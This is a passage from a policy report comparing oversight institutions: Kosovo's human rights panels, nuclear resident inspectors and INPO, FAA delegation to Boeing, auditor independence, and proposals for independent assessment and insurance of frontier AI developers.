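Otherwise the EU largely repeated the UN's design. The head of EULEX appointed the panel's members, one of whom was a judge from the mission. Their findings were advisory, and they could not recommend financial compensation or review court proceedings. Magda Mierzewska, the lawyer whom the European Court of Human Rights had lent to the UN panel, presided over the EU panel for several years.

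The EU panel received roughly 200 complaints in its first decade and rejected most of them, often because they concerned court cases or matters outside EULEX's executive powers. Its method of follow-up was better than the UN panel's. After finding a violation, it examined what the head of the mission had done in response and published its assessment. The mission's compliance was mixed. In two cases about people who had disappeared or been killed in 1999, the panel found that EULEX had violated the relatives' rights. In March 2017 it concluded that the head of the mission had carried out only some of its recommendations, and closed both cases.

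The relatives in those cases, known as KS and KD, then sued in the EU's courts. A lower court decided it had no jurisdiction over the EU's foreign missions. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice partly disagreed. It held that EU courts could hear claims about human rights violations unless the acts were directly related to political or strategic choices, and it sent the case back. The ruling gave the relatives a possible route to a binding judgment, though no guarantee of compensation. People with complaints against UNMIK have never had such a route.

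### Three explanations for the failure

One explanation is that the UN panel's powers were too weak. It could not compel UNMIK to produce investigation files, which delayed its work, but it still obtained enough of them to find hundreds of violations. Its inability to make binding decisions did more harm. The Ombudsperson had shown that UNMIK might follow advice when doing so took little effort, such as answering a letter, but advice was not enough when the remedy was compensation for hundreds of families.

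UNMIK controlled the panel's budget, staff, office and rules, which accounts for much of the late start and the lost complaints. However, moving the panel to UN headquarters, as its final report recommends for any successor, would have solved only some of these problems. Headquarters urged UNMIK to convene the panel in July 2007, but headquarters' lawyers had earlier insisted on removing the panel's power to compel evidence.

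The third explanation is that the UN would have refused to pay however the panel was designed. UNMIK said the General Assembly's 1998 resolution allowed compensation only for material damage and physical harm. This explains why it could not pay relatives of the missing for their distress, though the UN should have dealt with the restriction before inviting complaints. But the families in the lead camps claimed physical harm, and the UN turned them down for another reason. Prishtina Insight reports that the UN was wary of setting a precedent for cases such as the cholera epidemic in Haiti. Fear of precedent might also explain why UNMIK avoided a public apology, which would have cost nothing in itself.

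Even so, the UN does pay when it has bound itself to do so. Its employees can take disputes to an internal tribunal that issues binding judgments and can award money for moral harm. In 1954 the International Court of Justice advised that the General Assembly had no right to refuse to pay the awards of an earlier staff tribunal, even though the Assembly had created that tribunal. Staff have more leverage than camp residents, because the UN needs to recruit them and signs contracts with them. But the tribunals suggest that an internal body can obtain compensation for claimants if its decisions bind the organisation and there is money to pay its awards.

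The panel's dependence on UNMIK therefore best explains why it reached so few people and worked so slowly. Complainants went without compensation because the UN was reluctant to pay and the panel could not order it to.

### What internal review does better

Internal reviewers can often see material that outsiders cannot. UNMIK's legal office gave the panel confidential police files on condition that it did not disclose them. After reading dozens of these files, the panel could see failures that no single case would have revealed, such as poor supervision by prosecutors and a policy of giving the investigations low priority. Amnesty International, an outside organization, benefited from this access when it drew on about twenty of the panel's opinions for a critical report in 2013.

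Internal oversight may also be faster. An internal unit can interview witnesses on the day of an incident and change a faulty procedure without waiting for a legislature or a court. The panel took eight years to decide the lead case, but it was a small quasi-judicial body with too few lawyers. UNMIK's prosecutors, by contrast, produced an interim report on the 2007 shootings in about two months.

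Staff, whether police officers or engineers reporting to a committee of an AI company's board, may also speak more openly to a colleague who understands their work and is unlikely to embarrass them in public. There is little evidence from Kosovo of this, but more evidence that closeness to the institution can put off complainants. People had to pass guards to reach the panel, and its members feared that Kosovans would take it for part of UNMIK. The Ombudsperson's local offices, by contrast, had earned the trust of minorities who had good reason to fear officials.

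### When to combine the two

The strongest argument for relying on one body is that two can duplicate work and give conflicting answers. They can also leave a complainant without a decision while one waits for the other, as happened to the families in the lead-contaminated camps when the panel had to wait for the UN's claims process. A better rule would let the second body act if the first had not decided within, say, six months.

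Combining internal and external review helps most when the internal body can obtain information and the external body can act on it without the institution being able to stop it. The EU's arrangement came closer to this after the 2024 judgment, because a complainant could take a disputed case from an advisory panel to a court. The Venice Commission's original plan for Kosovo would have been weaker, since both the Ombudsperson and the panel would still have sent their findings to the head of UNMIK. Its main benefit would have been that, if he disagreed, he would have had to reject two sets of findings and explain why in public.

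The external body also needs a secure legal basis before the internal one opens. Otherwise, the institution can replace the external body with a weaker internal one, as UNMIK did in 2006.

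## Resident inspectors and delegated inspection in nuclear power and aviation

A safety regulator has to find faults before they hurt anyone, so it can't wait for complaints and then ask for the files, as Kosovo's advisory panel did with UNMIK. But the people who know most about those faults usually work for the company it regulates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore stations its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every detail of a new aircraft, so it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees.

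### Inspectors at every nuclear plant

The NRC's predecessor began a trial of resident inspectors in 1974, and the NRC assigned 20 of them to plants in 1978, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector, and each now has at least two. The NRC's *Benchmarking*, a comparison with other agencies, reports 119 resident inspectors at 57 locations.

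Plant owners must give NRC inspectors an office and unfettered access, and plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The owners cover most of the NRC's costs through compulsory fees, but they cannot choose their inspectors.

During the week, residents visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, and watch tests and repairs of important equipment. They also check whether the plant has fixed the problems it has recorded. Employees can bring them safety concerns. The NRC says residents sometimes inspect at night and on weekends. Specialists from regional offices visit to inspect areas such as engineering and radiation protection.

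Even so, the inspectors see only "small samples" of what happens at a plant, according to the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026). They concentrate on the equipment and activities that could put the public at greatest risk, rather than choosing samples at random.

The NRC grades each problem by how much it matters for safety. For reactor equipment, it estimates how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core:

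| Grade | Added yearly chance of core damage | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Too slight to grade | The owner fixes it, and it normally stays out of the public report |
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The owner fixes it, and the NRC publishes the finding |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Extra inspection of the cause |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader extra inspection |
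| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | The most extensive inspection, and possibly orders to the owner |

The NRC can also order a plant to shut down. The grades make its response more predictable, although engineers can still disagree about the estimates behind them.

Some evidence suggests that routine presence finds more than occasional large inspections. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reviews ten years of inspection findings, 972 in total, on how well owners identify and correct their own problems. Twelve were White, and none of those came from the team inspections held every two years.

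### Keeping residents independent

Residents usually live near the plant and see its employees every day, so they may come to trust them too much. The NRC discourages residents from attending social events with plant employees, and it has long tried to rotate them. *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*, an early report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the NRC planned to move residents at least every five years. The NRC had not yet enforced the rule because each move would cost a resident an average of $7,700, and many might have resigned.

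By 2013, the NRC was limiting resident inspectors to seven years at a plant (NRC, 2013). The March 2025 edition of the same manual chapter, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, omits this limit, though another NRC document may still impose it. The chapter requires residents to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. Managers must observe each inspector at work once a year, if practicable, and assess whether the inspector independently checks the owner's information.

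Rotation brings in people who may question what their predecessors accepted, but it also removes inspectors who know the plant well. The NRC's comparison found that similar agencies did not worry about objectivity and often had trouble filling posts. Their lack of concern is weak evidence that familiarity is harmless, since agencies that don't worry about objectivity may not check whether inspectors are losing it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) lists an investigation into inconsistent NRC guidance on residents' assignments and objectivity.

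### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water.

*Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that the industry and the NRC had both considered this danger in 1993 and concluded that plants would notice a leak before it caused serious corrosion. The resident inspector's unrestricted access to the plant did not correct this mistake. GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004) reports that the inspector saw evidence of rust and boric acid on the lid in 2000 but apparently did not realise how serious it was.

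The NRC had another chance in late 2001, after cracked nozzles had turned up at other plants. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year, then let the owner, FirstEnergy, run it until mid-February. *Davis-Besse*, a presentation by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a campaign group, criticises the NRC for dropping the order. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown.

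An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the task force blamed the NRC, the owner and the wider industry for not following up on earlier experience. It also blamed the NRC for not putting together information the agency already had. The NRC's managers accepted 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations. The plant stayed shut for two years, and the NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had corrected the organisational problems behind the damage.

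### The industry's own inspectors

After Three Mile Island, nuclear plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Its teams combine INPO staff with experienced people on loan from other plants. They spend about two weeks at a plant and compare it with the industry's best practice, a higher standard than the law requires.

INPO scores each plant from 1 (best) to 4. It keeps the scores and reports from the public, partly so that employees will speak openly, but tells the chief executives of other nuclear companies. A poor score can therefore embarrass an executive in front of peers, and it can also raise the company's insurance premiums. If a plant does not improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO's pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of executives.

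The companies accept this because an accident at one plant hurts them all. Three Mile Island turned the public against nuclear power in general, and US law makes every reactor owner contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the first layer of insurance. The owners also had little reason to keep safety methods from each other, since most sold electricity in separate territories.

INPO also benefits from working alongside a regulator that can close plants. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without enough effect. In early 1988, with the plant still closed, INPO sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

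The NRC can read INPO's evaluations, but a GAO review found no evidence that the NRC used them in place of its own inspections. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling, but only in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

How much INPO has improved safety is hard to tell, because the NRC's rules, the owners' equipment and the industry's experience improved over the same period. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Jeff Place of INPO gives most of the credit to the companies' own staff. INPO also failed to prevent the damage at Davis-Besse. It later warned in a confidential report that the root cause, putting production ahead of safety, might be a wider problem in the industry. The public learned of this warning because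 someone leaked the report (Ideastream Public Media, 2002).

### Fewer inspection hours

In February 2026 the NRC's staff proposed cutting routine inspections at a typical plant by 38 percent, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year. Congress and President Trump had told the agency to reduce the burden on owners. The staff also pointed to better performance. Since 2015, the average number of findings graded White or worse had been about 70 percent lower than in the previous fifteen years, and emergency reactor shutdowns were roughly half as common as in the early 2000s.

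This record supports some reduction, but the good results may be partly due to the inspections that the NRC is now cutting. The staff acknowledged that it could not calculate how many hours were enough, and warned that inspectors might miss hidden faults or take longer to notice early signs of decline. The cuts reduce the time inspectors spend checking for boric acid corrosion. This corrosion caused the damage at Davis-Besse, which had good grades until workers found the hole.

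The commissioners approved most of the plan on 25 March. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) shows that they cut engineering inspections further than the staff had proposed, to one team visit every three years instead of one every year. They kept the two residents at each plant and allowed the staff to restore inspections if safety declines significantly. Inspectors will also record fewer Green findings, because a problem must now have had an actual impact, such as putting a safety system out of action. This will make it harder for outsiders to see small problems accumulating.

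Owners are also taking over part of the security testing. By 2028 the NRC will stop leading the mock attacks that test plants' guards and will instead observe drills that the owners run, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects that Congress required the NRC-led tests after the attacks of September 2001.

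### Company employees who certify for the FAA

The FAA has relied on manufacturers' staff for decades. Since 2009 a unit within Boeing has reviewed designs and tests on the FAA's behalf under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. By the late 2010s the unit had about 1,500 members, while the FAA office that supervised it had fewer than 50 staff. The unit's members understood Boeing's aircraft better than most outsiders could, but Boeing paid them, much as companies pay their private auditors.

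In March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX, the twelfth version of an airliner from the 1960s. The MAX had larger engines that changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor failed, the software repeatedly forced the nose down. MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

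The FAA had left the safety assessment of MCAS largely to Boeing's unit. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but many of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft did not know this. Boeing also did not tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Business Jet Traveler, describing a congressional investigation, notes that Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result. A member of the unit had also raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA.

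Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted the MAX approved quickly. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the unit's members who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. Whistleblowers later told the Senate Commerce Committee that managers had ignored engineers' warnings and that production staff had worked under "relentless" schedule pressure.

The House investigation found a lack of transparency at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, but that December Congress passed a reform law with support from both parties.

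The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them. The FAA must approve the people who act on its behalf and can fine managers who interfere with them. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates the review of a new critical feature.

The law kept delegation, and unit members still work for Boeing. In 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing had made it harder to interfere with unit members, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoffs.

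### Where delegation stands now

After the crashes, the FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to fly. It did so for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. In September 2025 the FAA fined Boeing about $3.1 million for safety violations in the months around that accident, according to American Machinist.

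Later that month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates, with the two alternating weeks. The FAA reports that production quality over eight months was similar whether it or Boeing issued the certificates (FAA, 2026). Boeing regained the authority to issue them for all new MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July 2026.

The comparison is useful evidence about delegation, though Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was watching. It also concerned the fairly simple question of whether each aircraft matched an approved design. The MAX crashes resulted from the design itself, and Airways notes that the 2026 decision does not cover design approval.

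### What would be missing in AI

The grades and checks for reactors and aircraft depend on standards that took decades to develop. The NRC can estimate how much a faulty pump raises the risk of core damage, but nobody has an accepted way to calculate how much a gap in an AI model's safety testing raises the risk of a catastrophe. An inspector stationed at an AI developer would therefore have the same trouble as an inspector general in judging whether its tests were good enough. The proposed AI standards body could help, but only as fast as the underlying science allows.

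Nuclear inspectors also benefit because reactor designs change slowly. Most American reactors are decades old, and their owners mostly try to preserve the design, so resident inspectors can spend years learning how one plant works. AI developers replace their models within months and may change a model's safeguards even more often. This makes delegation especially risky, because the FAA's system failed on the new part of an old aircraft design, and much of a frontier model is new. If a government delegated safety reviews to developers' employees, it would need at least the disclosure duties and protections against interference that Congress added for aviation in 2020.

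There are few frontier AI developers, so a regulator could station inspectors at all of them. But their systems run in data centres in many places, and once a developer publishes a model's files, anyone can run a copy. A resident inspector would therefore need access to the company's test results, internal messages and computer logs more than to its buildings. Embedded evaluators could get some of this access. The NRC has not decided whether the next generation of nuclear reactors will need resident inspectors.

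An AI version of INPO would have to overcome developers' reluctance to reveal their methods to competitors. Unlike reactor owners, developers also do not share the cost of one another's accidents. A serious accident might still damage public trust in all of them, giving them some reason to cooperate. But they probably would not take criticism from their competitors seriously unless a regulator could delay their releases.

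## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Boeing employees checked the 737 MAX for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. Outside auditors face a similar conflict when the company they audit hires and pays them, as is usual in audits of financial accounts, food safety and many products. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

### A model of the conflict

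Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and must decide whether to report it or to "shade" the report by playing the fault down. Reporting it may lose the client. Shading the report may bring a fine or the loss of a licence if someone finds out. An auditor who cares only about money will shade when:

*chance of losing the client × value of the client > chance of getting caught × penalty*

If an honest report has a 50 percent chance of losing the auditor a client worth $200,000, honesty costs the auditor $100,000 on average. If slanting the report in the client's favor carries a 5 percent chance of being caught and a $1 million penalty, it costs $50,000 on average, so the auditor is better off financially slanting the report.

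A regulator could change this incentive by more than doubling either the penalty or the chance of detection. It could also assign auditors at random, so that clients cannot dismiss them or reward them with more work. Auditors would then gain nothing by pleasing the client, and even a small risk of getting caught would give them a reason to be honest.

The model is crude, since many auditors are honest even when it loses them business. It also leaves out two problems that random assignment does not solve. An assigned auditor could take a bribe, which with these numbers would be worth the risk if it exceeded $50,000, or save money by not doing the work, so someone still has to check the auditors.

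### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of these ideas comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The regulator could decertify dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Since a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

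Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

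- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid accurate auditors more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the others 40,000 or 35,000.

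Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors, which let the researchers compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

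Under the old system, auditors reported only 7 percent of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, while the re-checks found 59 percent over it. The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants they had been assigned than at their other plants, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the new system.

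About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than plants in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far over the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of extreme readings.

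The experiment cannot show how much randomly assigning auditors achieved by itself, because every plant in the new system got all the changes. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and checks alone would leave plants free to look for a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had a separate effect. But the researchers did not introduce the bonus at random, so something else that changed that year could have contributed to the jump.

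Two years is also a short time, and the people doing the re-checks might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Pollution is unusually easy to re-check, because two teams can take the same measurement at the same chimney with the same equipment.

### How the United States oversees company auditors

The United States left companies to choose their own auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud before the company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted a rule that companies change auditors regularly, but Congress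 did not adopt one.

Instead, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets standards for their work, inspects a selection of their audits and disciplines those that break the rules. In the model, the board raises both the chance that a dishonest auditor is caught and the penalty, but an auditor can still lose a client by being honest.

Public companies and brokers fund the board itself through a compulsory fee, which totals $306 million for 2026 according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). No company can withhold its share over an inspection it dislikes.

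The PCAOB says its inspections have "contributed meaningfully" to better audits, but it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Better evidence comes from countries that refused to let the board inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors in these countries were less likely than auditors open to inspection to warn that a client might fail or to report weak financial controls. This suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more willing to report problems, although the two groups of countries may differ in other ways.

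In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to fold the PCAOB into the SEC, but the proposal failed in the Senate. The SEC then cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million. It also appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at the audit firm EY (Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026)). He knows from that work how audits go wrong, but EY is one of the firms he now oversees.

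Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on audit firms' internal quality-control systems. In a June speech reported in CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*, he argued that a small, non-random selection of audits does not give "a complete view" of how a firm works. He is right about the sample, and fixing a firm's system could improve thousands of audits. But an auditor tempted to slant a report mainly fears that someone will re-check it, and his plan will probably make such checks less frequent.

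The SEC approved a revised quality-control standard on 2 November, and it takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the PCAOB had proposed dropping a requirement for the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems. The firms would have hired the expert themselves, so this check would have had the same weakness as an ordinary audit.

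Enforcement may be moving from the PCAOB to the SEC, which is hiring a group to investigate auditors. *Reading Between the Lines* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the SEC's chief accountant complained that audit firms "slow roll" PCAOB cases because the law keeps the cases confidential until they end. Clients and investors may therefore not hear about a bad audit for years, which weakens the penalty as a deterrent. The PCAOB can still impose severe penalties. In November it moved to revoke the registration of 97 audit firms, the most it has ever targeted at once (O'Bannon, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*, 2026).

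### Private verifiers for AI developers

AI developers have even more control over their assessments than companies have over their audits. An article in Fortune (2026) points out that the developers themselves decide what counts as passing a safety test, whereas a drug company does not have the final say on whether its trial results are good enough.

One proposed solution is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to check developers against set safety requirements. The idea comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets". AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises this as a system in which the government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Developers must pay one of these regulators for oversight, and the regulators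 compete for their business. Supporters think private bodies would understand the technology better than a government agency and could update their standards faster.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer that joined would have to meet a higher standard of care, and a private body would check that it did. In exchange, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer for damages. Ball wants the private body to oversee the whole company, including its research practices and internal models, because developers update their models almost weekly and any legal definition of a "frontier model" soon goes out of date.

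Lawmakers have taken up the idea. Connecticut has created a pilot programme, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs.

### The risk of lenient verifiers

AI Frontiers objects that under most of these plans the developer would choose and pay its verifier. Under the model, this problem could be worse in AI than in accounting, because there are few frontier developers and each would be a very valuable client. Suppose a developer is worth $10 million to a verifier and the probabilities stay the same. An honest report then costs the verifier $5 million on average. If a dishonest verifier has a 5 percent chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million for honesty to be more profitable, and a small verifier would go bankrupt long before paying that much.

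Supporters of IVOs can reply that the government could revoke a lax verifier's licence. A verifier with three such clients would then lose $30 million, which is enough to deter shading if the chance of getting caught is above about 17 percent. A regulator that repeated one in five assessments, as in Gujarat, could just about reach that level if the repeat always exposed the fault.

Two competent teams can get different results from the same AI model if they ask it different questions or give it different tools. This would make it hard to show that a verifier had been dishonest rather than unlucky. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring verifiers to keep the exact version of the model they tested and a full record of their methods.

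Reputation could also help, since a certificate from a verifier known to be lenient would not reassure customers or courts. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. But reputation was not enough, since most auditors there still reported unreliable figures.

A government could also keep licensed verifiers but take away the developer's right to choose among them. This would remove the verifiers' main incentive to be lenient, but also some of the competition that was supposed to make private regulators better than a government agency. Verifiers could still compete for assignments by being accurate, if the regulator could measure that.

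### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that selects and pays the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that this contribution would be $10 million to $50 million for a top company in 2025. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period.

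One precedent is the German inspection association TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than twenty business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers.

The fund would break the direct link between a developer and its assessor, but developers could still influence it. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to provide the initial funding. A developer unhappy with its assessment could threaten to stop contributing, and the fund's managers might then choose more lenient assessors for all developers.

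Contributions to the fund should be compulsory, as they are for the PCAOB. But even a voluntary fund would be better than having developers pay assessors directly, because a developer that left would have to explain why, and the other contributors could keep paying the assessors.

### Assignment by a public body

A regulator could adapt Gujarat's system for AI by assigning assessors from an approved list and paying them from a levy on developers. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient assessor, and the regulator could send a second team to repeat some of the work. But the government would also gain a new way to pressure companies. The regulator could send its harshest assessors to a developer that had criticised the government, so the selection should be random or someone outside the regulator should be able to check it.

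The most serious practical difficulty is the shortage of qualified assessors. Choosing an assessor at random does little good if only two or three teams can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and one of them may have recently worked for the developer. Assessors also need time to learn how a company's systems work, and those who move between rivals may carry secrets from one to another. Duflo and colleagues expected a similar problem in financial auditing and suggested assigning auditors for more than a year.

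A shortage of experienced AI assessors is a reason to start small, but it is not a reason to let developers choose their own. The same few teams would be available under any system, and a developer with the choice could still pick the most lenient. A regulator could assign the specialists it has to the most dangerous capabilities and use less specialised staff to check records and security. Gujarat's fund paid almost twice the usual price for an audit, and more auditors wanted to join than it needed. Guaranteed work at a good price would give people a reason to train as AI assessors, though they would need time to gain experience.

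### Liability insurance

AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance, which would compensate people harmed by their models. An insurer that overlooks a fault may have to pay for the resulting damage, so it has a financial reason to be strict. It could charge careless developers more, much as car insurers offer discounts for safer driving (*Insuring emerging risks*, 2025).

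Insurers may even invest in safety when their customers would not. LawAI, a research institute, compares this to fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, and although the owner does not profit from that protection, a company that insures the whole street pays fewer claims. An insurer covering several AI developers might likewise fund research into better safety tests that all of them could use.

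This only works if the insurer can estimate the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers covering businesses that use AI cannot see which models those businesses use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It also notes that insurance against cyberattacks took about twenty years to mature. Several large insurers have asked regulators for permission to limit their cover for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots (Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions*). Other insurers are entering the market, but to cover ordinary accidents. One new policy for small businesses, for example, covers water damage caused by a chatbot's faulty installation guide (*The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral).

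Rare catastrophes are much harder to price. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. A fair premium would be $500 million a year, before the insurer's costs. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the premium should be $5 billion, and insurers have no past disasters to help them tell which estimate is right. An insurer that set the premium too low could also collect it for many years before anyone discovered the mistake.

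Even with a correct estimate, the insurer would not care enough about the worst cases. If it had $20 billion, it would go bankrupt whether the damage was $20 billion or $500 billion, so it would have little more financial reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one.

The insurance system for nuclear power offers a partial answer. Reactor owners share the cost of damage above a first layer of private insurance. AI developers could do the same, up to a limit beyond which the government would pay. The insurer would then need to price only losses it could afford to cover. Insuring these losses would still encourage some useful checks, because weak security that lets criminals steal a model for fraud might also let someone steal it for an attack.

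Insurance also depends on victims being able to win in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that developers' secrecy makes it hard to establish who is responsible for harm, and proposes that they document their safety work more fully. A law that protected certified developers from lawsuits would weaken the insurer's incentive further, because the insurer would have no claims to pay.

An insurer would still need people who could inspect a developer, so it would face the same shortage of experts as a regulator. But the insurer would choose and pay the inspectors, and it would lose money if they missed something.

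## Laws and pledges that put frontier AI developers under oversight

Frontier AI developers still decide most of what outside inspectors see. By early December 2026, the European Union and California had laws in force that limit this freedom, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A stronger bill was pending in Congress. The best-known American arrangement, the White House Accord of September 2026, is a set of pledges rather than a law.

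The table compares the main instruments. It includes the general California law under which the state sued OpenAI in November.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Who oversees | What they can demand | Who picks the auditor | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | European Commission | Documents, access to models, changes to a model or its withdrawal | The Commission, for evaluations it orders | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
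| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | A published safety framework, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | No audit required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No audit required | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
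| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | Commerce Department | Audits, records, staff interviews, suspension of a model in an emergency | The developer | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | Each company's own board | Nothing by law | The developer | None |
| California Unfair Competition Law | In force; suit against OpenAI pending | Attorney General and courts | Documents and testimony, through subpoenas and the court case | No audit required | $2,500 per violation, surrender of profits, court orders |

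### The European Union's powers

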